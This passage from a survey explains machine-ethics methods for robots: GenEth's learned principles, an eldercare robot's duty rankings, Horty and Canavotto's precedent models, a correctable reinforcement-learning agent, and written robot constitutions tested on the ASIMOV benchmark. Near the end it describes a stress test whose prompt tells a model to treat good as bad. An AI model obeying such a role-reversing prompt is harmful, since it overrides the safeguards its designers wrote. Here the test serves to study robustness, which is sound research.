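In the second case, the driver is weaving in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the car should take over. The positive example is (0, 2, −2). The existing principle gets this wrong, because it rejects any loss of two points on autonomy. GenEth starts again from the lowest bounds, and this time a single clause cannot separate the positive examples from the negative ones, so it adds a second clause:

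(Δstaying in lane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1) or (Δstaying in lane ≥ 1)

The third case involves a driver who is speeding to a hospital, and the ethicist thinks the car should leave the driver alone. The principle already gives that answer, so GenEth does not change it. This is a small example of what the Andersons hope for, a correct verdict on a case that the program had not used. Six cases eventually produce five clauses. One action is preferable to another if at least one of these holds:

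- Δstaying in lane ≥ 1
- Δpreventing collisions ≥ 1
- Δpreventing imminent harm to people ≥ 1
- Δkeeping to the speed limit ≥ 1 and Δpreventing imminent harm ≥ −1
- Δstaying in lane, Δautonomy, Δkeeping to the speed limit and Δpreventing imminent harm are all ≥ −1

GenEth starts without a list of duties. The ethicist names the relevant features of each case, and the program turns each feature into a duty to increase or reduce it. The program also checks for contradictions. If two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts, either one verdict is mistaken or the description leaves something out, in which case the ethicist has to add a feature or widen a scale. In the fourth driving case, for instance, there is a bale of hay in the lane and a vehicle close behind that will hit the car if it brakes suddenly. The ethicist decided that a scale from −1 to 1 was too narrow for the harm at stake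 and widened it to run from −2 to 2.

### A robot that ranks its actions

In 2010 the Andersons put a learned principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot that reminded a patient to take medicine. *Robot Be Good*, in Scientific American, describes how a doctor entered the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, how many hours that harm would take to develop, and the same details for the benefit. The robot updated its scores as the hours passed. It reminded the patient once doing so became preferable to waiting, and emailed an overseer only if the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

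Anderson and Anderson give the principle for notifying the overseer in full. Notifying is preferable if any of three clauses holds: Δharm avoided ≥ 1; Δbenefit ≥ 3; or Δharm avoided ≥ −1, Δbenefit ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1. Since notifying normally lowers autonomy by two points, the last clause mostly supports leaving the patient alone. If a missed dose means only a slight loss of comfort, the difference in benefit is 2, and the robot doesn't report the patient.

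Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, ran a later robot with a wider range of actions, both in simulation and on a physical machine. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes how it works. The robot first reduces its situation to ten true-or-false statements, such as "the battery is low" or "the patient has refused medication". A decision tree trained on examples from the project's ethicist then uses these statements to score six possible actions on seven duties. Finally, the robot ranks the actions by comparing them in pairs, using a principle with ten clauses, and carries out the one that comes first.

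Suppose the robot has reminded the patient to take medicine, the patient has refused, and the battery is full. These are the scores on the five duties involved, with the actions in the order in which the robot ranks them:

| Action | Keeping commitments | Staying ready | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn that it will notify someone | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify the overseer | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
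| Look for another task | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Charge the battery | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage the patient | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind again | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Warning the patient is preferable to notifying the overseer because the two actions differ only on autonomy, and a warning reduces the patient's autonomy less. Warning is preferable to looking for another task under a different clause, which applies when an action is at least one point better on avoiding harm and no more than two points worse on doing good.

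Arkin's governor checks each proposed action and can block it, whereas the Andersons' principle selects what the robot will try to do next, including when to charge its battery. The robot therefore has no separate goal for the principle to constrain. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, regard giving the principle this role as an advantage, because behaving ethically also means helping people. But an error in the principle affects everything the robot does, and there is no independent check on the principle unless someone adds one.

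The method should also make it possible to justify an action by citing cases. Each clause comes from particular cases, so the robot's designers can trace a choice to the clause that decided it and the verdicts that produced that clause. In practice this took more work than the early papers suggest. Liao and colleagues, who include both Andersons, acknowledge that the eldercare robot as built could not explain its actions, because much of what it knew was implicit in the decision tree and the clauses. They propose an extra layer that treats each action as an argument and shows which clause defeats it. In the example, the argument for notifying the overseer fails because a warning achieves the same result while limiting autonomy less.

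### How often other ethicists agreed

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles with what they call an Ethical Turing Test. They gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about reminding patients to take medicine, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 (about 88%) matched the program's. On every question, most of the five agreed with the program.

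This is good evidence that the principles are not eccentric, but the figure overstates how well the method works. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. Without that person, the rate falls to 95 out of 112, or 85%. About 60% of the questions were also cases from the program's training, on which it gives the right answer by design. For those questions, the test measures whether other ethicists share the project's verdicts. That is worth checking because Anderson and colleagues had taken the verdicts for MedEthEx from two bioethicists and their own ethicist, whose views they described as reflecting a general consensus. Only the remaining 40%, about 11 questions, could show whether a principle extends to new cases. Each dilemma has two possible actions, so guessing would produce a match about half the time.

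The ethicists disagreed most about whether to press a patient who refuses treatment, the dilemma the project began with. Anderson and Anderson reply that nobody is likely to use an autonomous system in such a sensitive area, and that agreement was clearer in the other three areas. That is a reasonable answer for robots, but it narrows the range of decisions the method is suitable for.

### Whether agreement on some cases is enough

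The cases on which ethicists agree may be the easy ones. In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) point out that MedEthEx handled a dilemma whose answer is largely settled, because patients who are fully able to decide have a legal right to refuse treatment. Many other hospital dilemmas have far more controversial solutions.

The Andersons reply that people underestimate how much ethicists agree, because hard cases attract most of the discussion. They also reply that machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree. The first reply is probably right about everyday care. The second is harder to apply, because the principle gives verdicts on new cases without indicating whether ethicists would agree on them. Also, a robot outside a closed bedroom door cannot avoid deciding by waiting for instructions, because waiting is itself a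 choice. Anderson and Anderson suggest that a future version could attach a probability to each clause, based on how large a majority agreed on the cases behind it. This would at least show where agreement was weak.

Another objection is that the choice of duties already involves moral judgement. The eldercare robot has duties to keep commitments, stay ready, avoid harm, do good, avoid leaving the patient without interaction, respect autonomy and prevent long periods of immobility. It has no duty to respect privacy, so it could take account of an intrusion into a bedroom only if somebody scored the intrusion as a loss of autonomy. Setting the scales also involves moral judgement. In MedEthEx, trying again never scores worse than −1 on autonomy, however often the worker has already asked.

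The Andersons answer that the list of duties is open to additions, and that contradictions between cases will reveal what is missing. This works when someone enters two cases that contradict each other. But if none of the training cases depends on privacy, no contradiction will reveal that a duty about privacy is missing. Meier and colleagues had a similar difficulty with justice, one of the four standard principles of medical ethics. They left it out of their system because they found no consensus on how to distribute medical resources fairly. The system therefore doesn't assess whether a treatment costs too much, and the user has to settle that separately.

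A more serious objection is that a principle fitted to a few cases will fail on new ones, and the published principles are clear enough to check this. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child, and the car could take control and steer back. The first driving clause favours taking control, which is better for staying in lane, but the third favours leaving the driver alone, which is better for preventing harm. When clauses conflict like this, Liao and colleagues treat neither action as preferable, so the principle gives the car no reason to spare the child.

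The eldercare principle can rank actions wrongly even when its clauses do not conflict. The clause that ranks a warning above looking for another task sets no effective limit on the loss of autonomy. This does little damage while the robot's most intrusive action is notifying an overseer. But if a designer gave the robot the ability to hold a patient down, and scored this at 2 for avoiding harm, −1 for doing good and −2 for autonomy, the same clause would rank holding the patient down above a warning, and no other clause would favour the warning.

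Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases cannot cover everything a driver might do, and they describe verdicts on untested cases as provisional. Their remedy is to add cases. If an ethicist entered the swerving driver as a seventh, GenEth would have to tighten the first clause, which would remove the error. But somebody has to think of the case first, and with a car that may happen only after an accident. GenEth should help with this, because it suggests types of cases that might refine a principle further.

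Some evidence on the size of the problem comes from METHAD, an advisory program that Meier and colleagues built. It learned from 69 clinical cases, using a network of weighted connections instead of logical clauses. It agreed with the ethicists' verdicts on 92% of its training cases but only 75% of new ones. It did particularly badly on competent patients who refuse highly beneficial treatment, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who decline blood transfusions. On a scale from 0 (strongly against treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour), its recommendations for these patients were 0.3 to 0.6 too high, because a large medical benefit had coincided with treatment in many of the training cases. The researchers reduced the error by adding cases in which autonomy was decisive. GenEth learns differently and might do better or worse, but both programs depend on someone supplying the right cases.

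Meier and colleagues chose a network partly because they expected logical rules for clinical ethics to become long and convoluted. The eldercare principle already contains 70 bounds, which makes it much harder to review than Shim and Arkin's six rules. A nurse would struggle to find the clause that permits an unlimited loss of autonomy. GenEth translates its clauses into English, which helps, but a reader still has to work out how they combine.

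Like the proposals for binding precedents, some later work uses cases without looking for a single principle behind them. In *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues guide a robot with cases drawn from several moral theories, because there is no agreement on which theory is correct. Researchers have also begun to give language models cases about patient autonomy. Mugu's *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* compares the models' judgements with those of people. A language model needs no hand-assigned scores, so nobody has to choose duties and scales in advance, but it also has no list of bounds that someone could check to find a clause that puts no limit on the loss of autonomy.

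## Letting past decisions bind the robot directly

GenEth uses agreed cases to find a principle, which the robot then consults. A designer can instead let the cases themselves guide or limit each new decision.

### Retrieving past cases for a person to read

An early program of this kind, Bruce McLaren's SIROCCO, left the decision to a person. Given a new problem in engineering ethics, it retrieved past cases and provisions of a code of ethics that were likely to be relevant. McLaren (2003) explains in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* that the program needed cases because ethical principles are abstract and open-textured, so a computer cannot simply deduce what follows from them. A duty to protect the public, for instance, does not specify cracked beams or leaking valves. But experts who decide a case often state which facts made a principle apply. A large collection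 of these links between facts and a principle defines the principle extensionally, by its instances rather than by a general statement of when it applies.

McLaren tested this by comparing SIROCCO with a version that ignored the links between principles and facts. The full program was better at predicting which principles and past cases were relevant to a new problem than either that version or a program that searched the full text of the cases. The experts' decisions therefore contained usable information about what the principles meant in practice.

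Neither SIROCCO nor McLaren's other program, Truth-Teller, which compares pairs of cases about telling the truth, recommended an action. According to *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011), one obstacle to doing so is that people base ethical decisions on widely varying beliefs, often tied to religion. A list of relevant cases can help an engineer who has a week to think, but a robot outside a bedroom door needs to know which actions the past decisions allow.

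### A childminder that follows the parents' decisions

In 2022 Ilaria Canavotto and John Horty, of the University of Maryland, proposed that machines could acquire norms the way common-law courts do. They suggest a robot childminder as a possible application, which would treat the parents' decisions about the children as its case law. Canavotto (2023), in *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning*, describes the resulting body of norms as piecemeal, distributed and responsive to particular circumstances. In a household, the parents would decide one request at a time, and nobody would have to write a full rule book. Both parents could contribute, each making decisions about a specific child in a specific situation.

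Horty illustrates the underlying reasoning with a family in which the parents, Jack and Jo, have agreed to respect each other's decisions. Emma has done her homework but not finished her dinner, and she asks to stay up and watch television. Jo agrees because Emma is now nine. The next day Max, who is twelve, asks for the same thing, having finished neither his dinner nor his homework. Jack refuses because of the homework, and Max objects that the household now has a rule in favour of children aged nine and over.

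If Jo's rule were strict, Max would be right. Under the usual account of precedent, Jack may narrow the rule by adding "unless they have not done their homework", since the new version still lets Emma stay up. He may not add "if they have finished their dinner", because Emma hadn't. Legal theorists have discussed at length why a court that is free to improve a rule should have to respect exactly these limits.

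In Horty's reason model, later decisions are bound by how earlier decisions ranked the reasons, rather than by a rule. Jo's decision ranked Emma's age above her unfinished dinner, so Jack cannot refuse Max because of the dinner alone. He can refuse because of the unfinished homework, since Jo has never ranked a child's age above it. Horty proved that this model and the narrowing of rules always permit the same decisions, so the limits on narrowing a rule follow from respect for earlier rankings.

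### The model step by step

The model describes a situation as a set of factors. Each factor favours one of two outcomes, such as allowing a treat or refusing it. A reason is a set of factors that all favour the same outcome, and it holds in a situation if all its factors are present. A precedent then has three parts:

c = (X, R, s)

Here X is the situation, s is the outcome, and R is the reason given for that outcome. R must hold in X and favour s.

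Each precedent creates a priority between reasons. Let A be a reason for the outcome that lost and B a reason for the outcome that won. The precedent ranks A below B, written A < B, if and only if:

A ⊆ X and R ⊆ B

The first condition means that A was present when somebody made the decision. The second means that B contains the reason that person gave. So the stated reason outranks every opposing reason that was present, and so does any reason that adds further favourable factors to it.

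A case base is inconsistent if one precedent in it ranks A below B and another ranks B below A. If the case base is consistent, a new decision is permitted when adding it would not create an inconsistency. An outcome is forced when every permitted decision has that outcome.

Here is a constructed example with a single precedent. On Monday a child asks for a biscuit. She has done her homework and eaten her dinner, which both favour allowing it, but bedtime is near, which favours refusing. Her mother allows the biscuit because the homework is done. This produces two rankings:

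{bedtime} < {homework}

{bedtime} < {homework, dinner}

On Tuesday the child has done her homework and bedtime is near, but she has not eaten dinner. The only factor against the biscuit is bedtime. Refusing on that ground would rank homework below bedtime and reverse Monday's ranking, so the robot must allow the biscuit. The missing dinner makes no difference because the mother's decision did not rely on dinner.

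Wednesday is the same as Tuesday, except that the child has also had sweets. The robot still cannot refuse because of bedtime alone. It can refuse because of the sweets, alone or together with bedtime, since the child had no sweets on Monday and that day's decision therefore did not rank homework above them. It may also allow the biscuit, and the precedent does not settle which it should do.

The reason the parents give for Wednesday's decision affects later ones. If they refuse the biscuit because of the sweets alone, the sweets now outrank homework. The robot must then refuse a child who has had sweets and has only her homework in her favour, even in the middle of the afternoon. If they refuse because of the sweets and bedtime together, the afternoon case remains open. A reason with fewer factors binds the robot in more cases, which most parents are unlikely to have in mind when they give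 one.

### Whether to trust the stated reason

The result model avoids this problem by ignoring the stated reason and treating all the factors that favoured the outcome as the reason, so Monday's ranking is only {bedtime} < {homework, dinner}. A precedent then forces a decision only when the new situation is at least as strong for the winning side, meaning that all the favourable factors are present again and there is no opposing factor that the precedent lacked. Horty now calls this the *a fortiori* model and treats it as a special case of the reason model.

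With Monday's decision as the only precedent, the two models give these results:

| New situation | Reason model | Result model |
|---|---|---|
| Homework, dinner, bedtime near | Must allow | Must allow |
| Homework, bedtime near | Must allow | May do either |
| Homework, bedtime near, sweets | May do either, but a refusal must cite the sweets | May do either |
| Dinner, bedtime near | May do either | May do either |

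Each precedent settles more situations under the reason model than under the result model. With ten possible factors on each side, there are 1,048,576 possible situations. A precedent with five factors present on each side, decided because of one of them, settles 16,384 of these situations under the reason model but only 1,024 under the result model. Even the larger number is less than 2% of the total. Some situations are more common than others, so a few well-chosen precedents might cover a larger share of a child's actual requests, but most combinations would still be unsettled for a new robot.

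The reason model's extra reach depends on parents giving accurate reasons. A mother who says "because you've done your homework" may have assumed that the child had also eaten dinner. Under the reason model, the robot would then give biscuits to a child who has done the homework but skipped dinner, and it could cite the mother's words to justify this. The result model would leave that decision open. A cautious designer could use the result model by default and switch to the reason model when a parent has confirmed the reason, but the robot would have to ask parents more questions.

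### When two parents disagree

Suppose that on Tuesday the father is at home, knows nothing about Monday, and refuses the biscuit because bedtime is near. Monday's precedent ranks homework above bedtime, and Tuesday's reverses that ranking. Under the original definition, a new decision is permitted only if the case base is consistent. No new decision can remove the contradiction, so this one disagreement would leave the robot with no permitted decision on any other matter in the same case base.

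Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, develops a way out that Horty had sketched. Let Γ be the case base and inc(Γ) the set of pairs of reasons that it ranks in both directions. A new decision c is permitted if:

inc(Γ ∪ {c}) ⊆ inc(Γ)

A decision may repeat an existing contradiction but must not create a new one. If the case base is consistent, this rule gives the same results as the original definition. Canavotto proves that at least one decision is always permitted, however badly the precedents conflict. In every situation, the robot therefore must allow, must refuse, or may do either, and it is never required to do both.

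The proof leads to a practical test that uses two kinds of precedent. A defeater of a proposed decision is a past case with the opposite outcome, in which the proposed reason was present but was outweighed by a reason that is also present now. A supporter is a past case with the same outcome, decided for the proposed reason or part of it, even though every opposing factor present now was also present then. The model forbids a decision only if the decision has a defeater and no supporter.

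In the constructed example, the mother's decision on Monday and the father's on Tuesday give these results:

| New situation | What the robot may do |
|---|---|
| Homework, bedtime near | Either |
| Homework, dinner, bedtime near | Must allow |
| Homework, bedtime near, sweets | Must refuse |
| Homework, dinner, bedtime near, sweets | Either, but the reason must include dinner or sweets |

If the child has eaten dinner, the father's refusal doesn't support refusing again, because she hadn't eaten when he refused. The mother's decision still supports allowing the biscuit. If the child has had sweets but no dinner, the mother's decision doesn't support allowing it, because there were no sweets on Monday. The parents disagree about homework and bedtime, but their decisions still settle some situations that involve both.

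Canavotto's example is about tax residence. Mr A moved abroad and asked to change his tax residence. He had a permanent job in the new country, but he lost because he had spent only one month there. Mrs B had also spent only one month there and had a permanent job and a local bank account. She won because of her job, so the two decisions contradict each other. Mr C has spent one month abroad and has a permanent job there, but he still owns a house in his home country. He must lose because his only argument is his job, and that argument failed for Mr A. Mrs B's success doesn't help him, because she did not own a house at home.

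When the robot may do either, Canavotto suggests comparing the precedents. One decision is better than another if it has fewer defeaters and at least as many supporters. This does not help with homework and bedtime alone, where each outcome has one defeater and one supporter. It is also a questionable way to settle family disagreements, because a parent who is at home more often would set more precedents and usually win. Whether that parent should win depends on who has authority, which cannot be settled by counting precedents. The test seems better used to find contradictions, which a childminder can report to both parents that evening. Courts may not have this option, because they have to work with old decisions whose judges may be dead.

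Canavotto also shows that the check is fast. The test for defeaters and supporters requires one comparison for each precedent with the opposite outcome and two for each precedent with the same outcome. With 500 of each, that is at most 1,500 comparisons, which would not delay a robot noticeably. Comparing every possible pair of opposing reasons instead would be impractical with a realistic number of factors, since 20 on each side already give more than a trillion pairs.

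### Matters of degree

The basic model treats every factor as either present or absent, but bedtime can be an hour away or five minutes away. Researchers have extended the model to include dimensions, which are features that a situation can have to different degrees. If a parent allowed a biscuit 20 minutes before bedtime, the robot should also allow one at 40 minutes, other things being equal, but it is free to refuse at five minutes.

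However, adding dimensions can unexpectedly free the robot from a past decision that bound it in the simpler model. In the constructed example, eating dinner was a factor in favour of the biscuit, but its absence on Tuesday was not a factor against. Now suppose the robot records how much dinner the child ate, which was all of it on Monday and half on Tuesday. "She ate no more than half" is a reason to refuse, and it was not present on Monday, so the mother's decision did not outrank it. The robot may therefore refuse the biscuit on Tuesday, although the simpler model required it to allow it.

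A later decision-maker can distinguish the precedent in the same way whenever the new situation is even slightly weaker on any dimension. The mother's statement that homework was the reason therefore has no effect, and the reason model gives the same results as the result model. In later work, Horty addresses this by refining the priority ordering itself. For a designer, the lesson is that more detailed measurements can loosen a constraint, because they provide more grounds for distinguishing a precedent.

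### Whether intermediate factors matter

Another extension adds intermediate factors, which are conclusions the system draws from basic facts and uses as reasons. Suppose a child has done her homework, but a parent refuses her a biscuit because her yawning shows she is tired. The next day she is not yawning, but she was awake until midnight. If the case base contains only the basic facts, the precedent establishes only that yawning outweighs homework, so the robot may allow the biscuit. If the case base records that the parent refused because the child was tired, and a late night also counts as making her tired, the robot must refuse.

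Researchers in AI and law disagree about whether a model needs this extra layer. The biscuit example supports including it, because adding it changes the verdict and the parent was concerned about tiredness, not yawning. A sceptic can answer that the designer should have listed "tired" as a factor from the start and left another part of the software to determine whether the child is tired. The simple model would then give the right verdict without the extra layer.

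That answer works when the intermediate question is easy. But a child may have been awake until midnight and then slept all afternoon, and parents may disagree about whether she is tired. The robot would then need precedents on tiredness as well as biscuits, and the designer would have reintroduced the extra layer elsewhere in the system. The layer therefore seems to matter most for open-textured terms, such as "uninvited" in the rule about the bedroom.

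### The case for precedents and the objections to it

The best argument for precedents is that people already produce them. Parents decide about biscuits every day and usually give a reason, but few could score their child's sleep between −2 and 2 or foresee every exception to a rule about snacks. The model also needs no measure of similarity between cases, unlike Ramanayake and Nallur's third care robot.

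The reason model also separates situations in which past decisions force an outcome from those they leave open, which a learned principle like the Andersons' does not do. If a designer gave an eldercare robot the ability to hold a patient down, and listed physical restraint as a factor against an action, no earlier decision about reminders or warnings could force the robot to use restraint. The robot could detect that its precedents did not settle the question, but it would still need some way to answer it.

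Horty also argues that precedent is a reasonable way to combine the values of different people into a shared ranking. Each person decides the cases that come up and respects what others have already settled, so nobody has to negotiate the whole ranking in advance. This suits a household or a care home, where several people have a say but rarely sit down together to write policy.

However, much depends on the list of factors. Suppose a mother refuses to allow television because of an exam the next morning, and the robot has no factor for exams. The case base will then contain a refusal with a reason that doesn't explain it, or with no reason. The Andersons' method has the same weakness with duties that nobody thought to include.

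The model also assumes that each factor always favours the same outcome. A visit from grandparents may be a reason to let a child stay up on one evening and a reason to send her to bed early on another. Designers can split such a factor into several narrower ones, but this makes the list longer and means fewer situations match any precedent.

A robot also has more than two options. It could offer an apple instead of the biscuit, or suggest asking again after dinner. At the seminar that Ciabattoni and colleagues reported on, a working group built its own model of reasons that also allowed only two choices, though its members thought they could overcome this limit. The simplest solution is to treat each possible action as a separate question with the answers "permitted" and "not permitted". The precedents would then rule out some of the planner's options without choosing among the rest, much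 as Arkin's governor does.

Finally, a precedent can be a mistake. A tired parent may give in on a Friday night, and the model gives that decision the same force as one that both parents thought about carefully. Courts can overrule bad precedents, and parents could similarly delete the case. They would first have to notice that the case led to an odd decision by the robot, so the robot should be able to show which precedent required that decision. The model makes this easy, since every forced outcome follows from particular cases.

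### Agents that people correct one case at a time

The closest implementations are simulated agents that learn reasons from correction. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) describes one whose correction procedure is based on an idea from Canavotto and Horty's 2022 paper. The agent learns its task by reinforcement learning, trying out actions and coming to prefer those that bring a reward. It learns its moral obligations separately.

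The agent's world is a grid with two shores and a narrow bridge between them. The agent has to carry a package across as fast as possible. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown if nobody pulls them out in time. The agent also knocks a person off the bridge if it moves onto their square.

Suppose the agent has already learned two defeasible rules, to wait if somebody is on the bridge and to carry out a rescue if somebody is drowning. It has not learned which is more important. One person is now drowning, and another is standing on the bridge, blocking the way to the rescue. The agent goes through these steps:

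1. It finds that no available action satisfies both rules, and picks one of the rules at random. Suppose it picks waiting.
2. A filter called a shield removes the actions that would break the chosen rule. Here it removes only the move onto the bridge.
3. The agent takes one of the remaining actions, such as standing still.
4. A "moral judge", which can be a person or a program, tells the agent what it should have done and why. Here, it should have carried out the rescue because somebody was drowning.
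5. The agent adds this rule if it does not have it yet, and ranks it above the rule it had followed.

The next time both rules apply, the agent goes to the rescue. As in the reason model, a single judgement with a reason attached produces a ranking. But the agent keeps only the ranking, with no case base in which to look up the circumstances of the judgement. Each rule also depends on a single fact, and the agent compares rules in pairs, so two lesser considerations can never combine to outweigh a greater one. In the reason model they can, which is why a parent could refuse a biscuit because of sweets and bedtime together.

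Contradictory corrections are a more immediate problem. If a second judge later told the agent to wait because somebody was on the bridge, the agent would rank each rule above the other, which the logic does not allow. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future work, and they planned to start with an automated judge partly to avoid it. Canavotto's method for contradictory precedents is an obvious candidate for handling such feedback, but the agent would have to start storing cases to use it.

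In the master's thesis *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Saarland University), Dargasz (2025) built the first such agent and ran it in simulated bridge worlds. Its reasoning unit determines the current obligations and passes them to specialised software modules. For example, a shield can stop the agent from pushing people off the bridge, while a neural network trained for rescues carries them out. In initial tests, the agent learned its reasons from corrections and then acted on them.

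This is a useful demonstration that the parts work together. But the judge was a program that applied rules written in advance, so the agent was recovering a ranking that somebody had already worked out. The tests don't provide evidence about corrections from busy people who give incomplete reasons and sometimes change their minds.

The bridge example also shows that one correction can affect cases the judge didn't have in mind. Dargasz considers an agent that has learned to put rescue first and therefore pushes a person off the bridge to reach someone who is drowning, and regards its reasoning as arguably sound. But a judge who said "you should have rescued her" may not have meant that the agent should push someone else into the water to do it. The thesis also discusses the framework's neglect of consequences and their probabilities. If rescue always ranks first, a rescue attempt that will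 almost certainly fail takes priority over the safety of the person on the bridge.

An agent that starts with no moral rules also has to do something wrong before anyone corrects it. In the simulation, the agent can ignore a drowning person before it gets its first lesson about rescue. Nobody is hurt in a grid simulation, but parents would have to give a robot childminder a good stock of decisions before leaving it alone with a child. Neither Baum and colleagues nor Dargasz reports a trial on a physical robot, and the childminder remains a proposal.

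Somebody also has to supply the factors. In the bridge world, the simulation labels each situation with the morally relevant facts. For a real set of norms, such as a traffic code, the work would be enormous. The AXAIS project, led by Agata Ciabattoni, Horty and Cristinel Mateis, aims to automate part of it. According to the Vienna research fund WWTF, the project combines language processing, logic and legal reasoning to translate large collections of norms into a form that machines can apply and explain, and to derive complex norms from simple decisions.

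## Stating the rules in ordinary language for a language model to apply

Arkin's constraints, the Andersons' duties and Horty's factors all depend on someone translating situations into symbols. In 2009 roboticists gave this as their reason for not implementing Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall this remark in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* and argue that language models have removed the obstacle, because a designer can now give a model the rules in English and have it apply them.

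The main advantage of rules in ordinary language is that one rule can cover many cases. A household robot should not put a soft toy on a hot stove, serve peanuts to somebody with a nut allergy or point a knife at anyone, and no list of such actions could be complete. A logical system needs a rule and a way to detect a violation for each one. A language model already has some information about how heat damages toys, so "avoid actions that could cause harm" may be enough. It may also be able to infer a rule's purpose. Given the rule against entering a bedroom uninvited and a report of a thud followed by silence, it could conclude that the rule was not meant to stop the robot from helping someone who may be injured.

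### Where the written rules enter

In most robots of this kind, a vision-language model takes camera images and a text request as input and chooses a step such as "pick up the cup". Separate software then moves the arm. The designer puts the rules into the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. They can go into the prompt for proposing tasks, the prompt for a later check that screens the proposals, or both.

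A rule written in a prompt only makes some outputs more likely than others, unlike a prohibition in Arkin's governor, so developers have to measure how often the model follows it.

### AutoRT's robot constitution

Google DeepMind tried this on a large scale with AutoRT, a system for collecting training data. Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*, describe how 53 robots made about 77,000 attempts at tasks over seven months in four office buildings. The robots found their own tasks in these steps:

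1. A vision-language model describes what the camera shows and names five objects.
2. A language model reads this description, along with the rules, and proposes tasks.
3. A further call to a language model, again with the rules, either assigns each task to a method (remote control by a person, a scripted routine or a learned controller) or rejects it and gives a reason.
4. The system picks one of the accepted tasks at random, and the robot attempts it.

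The group called its rules a robot constitution, after Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model uses written principles to criticise its own answers. Some rules were adapted from Asimov's laws. Others required the robot to avoid people, animals, sharp or fragile objects and electrical equipment, and some described its body, which had one arm and could lift only a limited weight.

To test the rules, Ahn and colleagues set up five scenes containing things the robot should leave alone, such as knives and lifelike toy animals. They counted how many of the tasks were acceptable, meaning safe and feasible:

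| | No screening | Screening without the rules | Screening with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals made without the rules | 9 of 50 (18%) | 5 of 34 (15%) | 8 of 14 (57%) |
| Proposals made with the rules | 35 of 50 (70%) | 26 of 39 (67%) | 25 of 30 (83%) |

The numbers are small, but screening without the rules did not help, so the improvement came from the text of the rules and not from a second look. Even with the rules in both places, five of the 30 remaining tasks were unacceptable.

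In ordinary scenes, the system proposed 259 tasks, of which 31 were unsuitable. The screening step rejected 17 of these, along with 28 acceptable tasks. The other 14 unsuitable tasks were all for remote control, and the human operators refused them. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that putting rules in a prompt does not guarantee that the model will follow them. They kept conventional safety controls on the robots and had each person supervise three to five robots. Another weakness was that the model that proposed tasks received a description instead of the image, so if the description left out a pair of scissors, the rule about sharp objects had nothing to apply to.

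### Generating rules from imagined accidents

Ahn's group wrote its rules by hand. Sermanet and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, had models generate them from pictures of dangerous scenes. A vision-language model looked at ordinary photographs of homes and offices and suggested changes that would make them dangerous, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator made the changes. The vision-language model then invented several contexts for each new picture, wrote good and bad instructions for each context, and wrote rules against the bad ones. One rule was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". The contexts matter because picking up a chainsaw may be right for a demolition robot but wrong for a robot butler.

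This produces thousands of overlapping rules. The most successful method of combining them has a model go through the list and add a rule to the constitution only if the constitution does not already cover it and it causes no ethical conflict. The same process can start from hospital injury reports, but the robot constitutions in the experiments came only from the edited images. The group also generated some constitutions from science fiction.

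The group then revises the rules through a process it calls auto-amending. A language model invents a situation in which following a rule would be wrong, writes an amendment to deal with it, and repeats the process. For example, a robot that may never injure a human could refuse to perform life-saving surgery, so the model amends the rule to require the robot to minimise harm. Townsend and colleagues find exceptions in a similar way, but they ask carers, lawyers and users to think of the problems. A model can do this far more often, but it may miss the same problems as the model that wrote the rule.

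Most of the generated rules are sensible and rather bland, such as respecting people's privacy and property. A few are strange. One requires the robot to avoid touching door handles without adult supervision, which would confine a care robot to one room. Sermanet and colleagues say that some hospitals might want this rule, and that people should review and edit any constitution before using it.

### What the ASIMOV benchmark measures

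The group built the ASIMOV benchmark to compare constitutions. It is a set of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. Some questions come with an image. Others are based on reports from US emergency departments, such as one in which a man is slicing carrots on a mandoline and the instruction is to forget the guard. The benchmark also includes invented moral dilemmas. The score is the percentage of answers that match human judgements.

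The main result is 84.3%, averaged over two conditions, for a constitution of 128 generated rules after ten rounds of amendment. In the normal condition, the model (Gemini 1.5 Pro) simply answers. In the reversed condition, the prompt tells it to treat good as bad and bad as good while still following any constitution it has, to test how much the written rules contribute by themselves.

| Constitution | Normal | Reversed | Average |
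|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules from images, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

For a robot working normally, the score rose modestly, from 83.6% without a constitution to 87.7% with one. Part of the gain may come from the wording of the question. Without a constitution, the model had to decide whether an instruction was undesirable, and with one, whether it violated the constitution, which Sermanet and colleagues consider less ambiguous. The three-word constitution "Do no harm" scored 86.3% in the same condition. The group also tried 339 constitutions and reported the best, so its score is likely to be partly luck.

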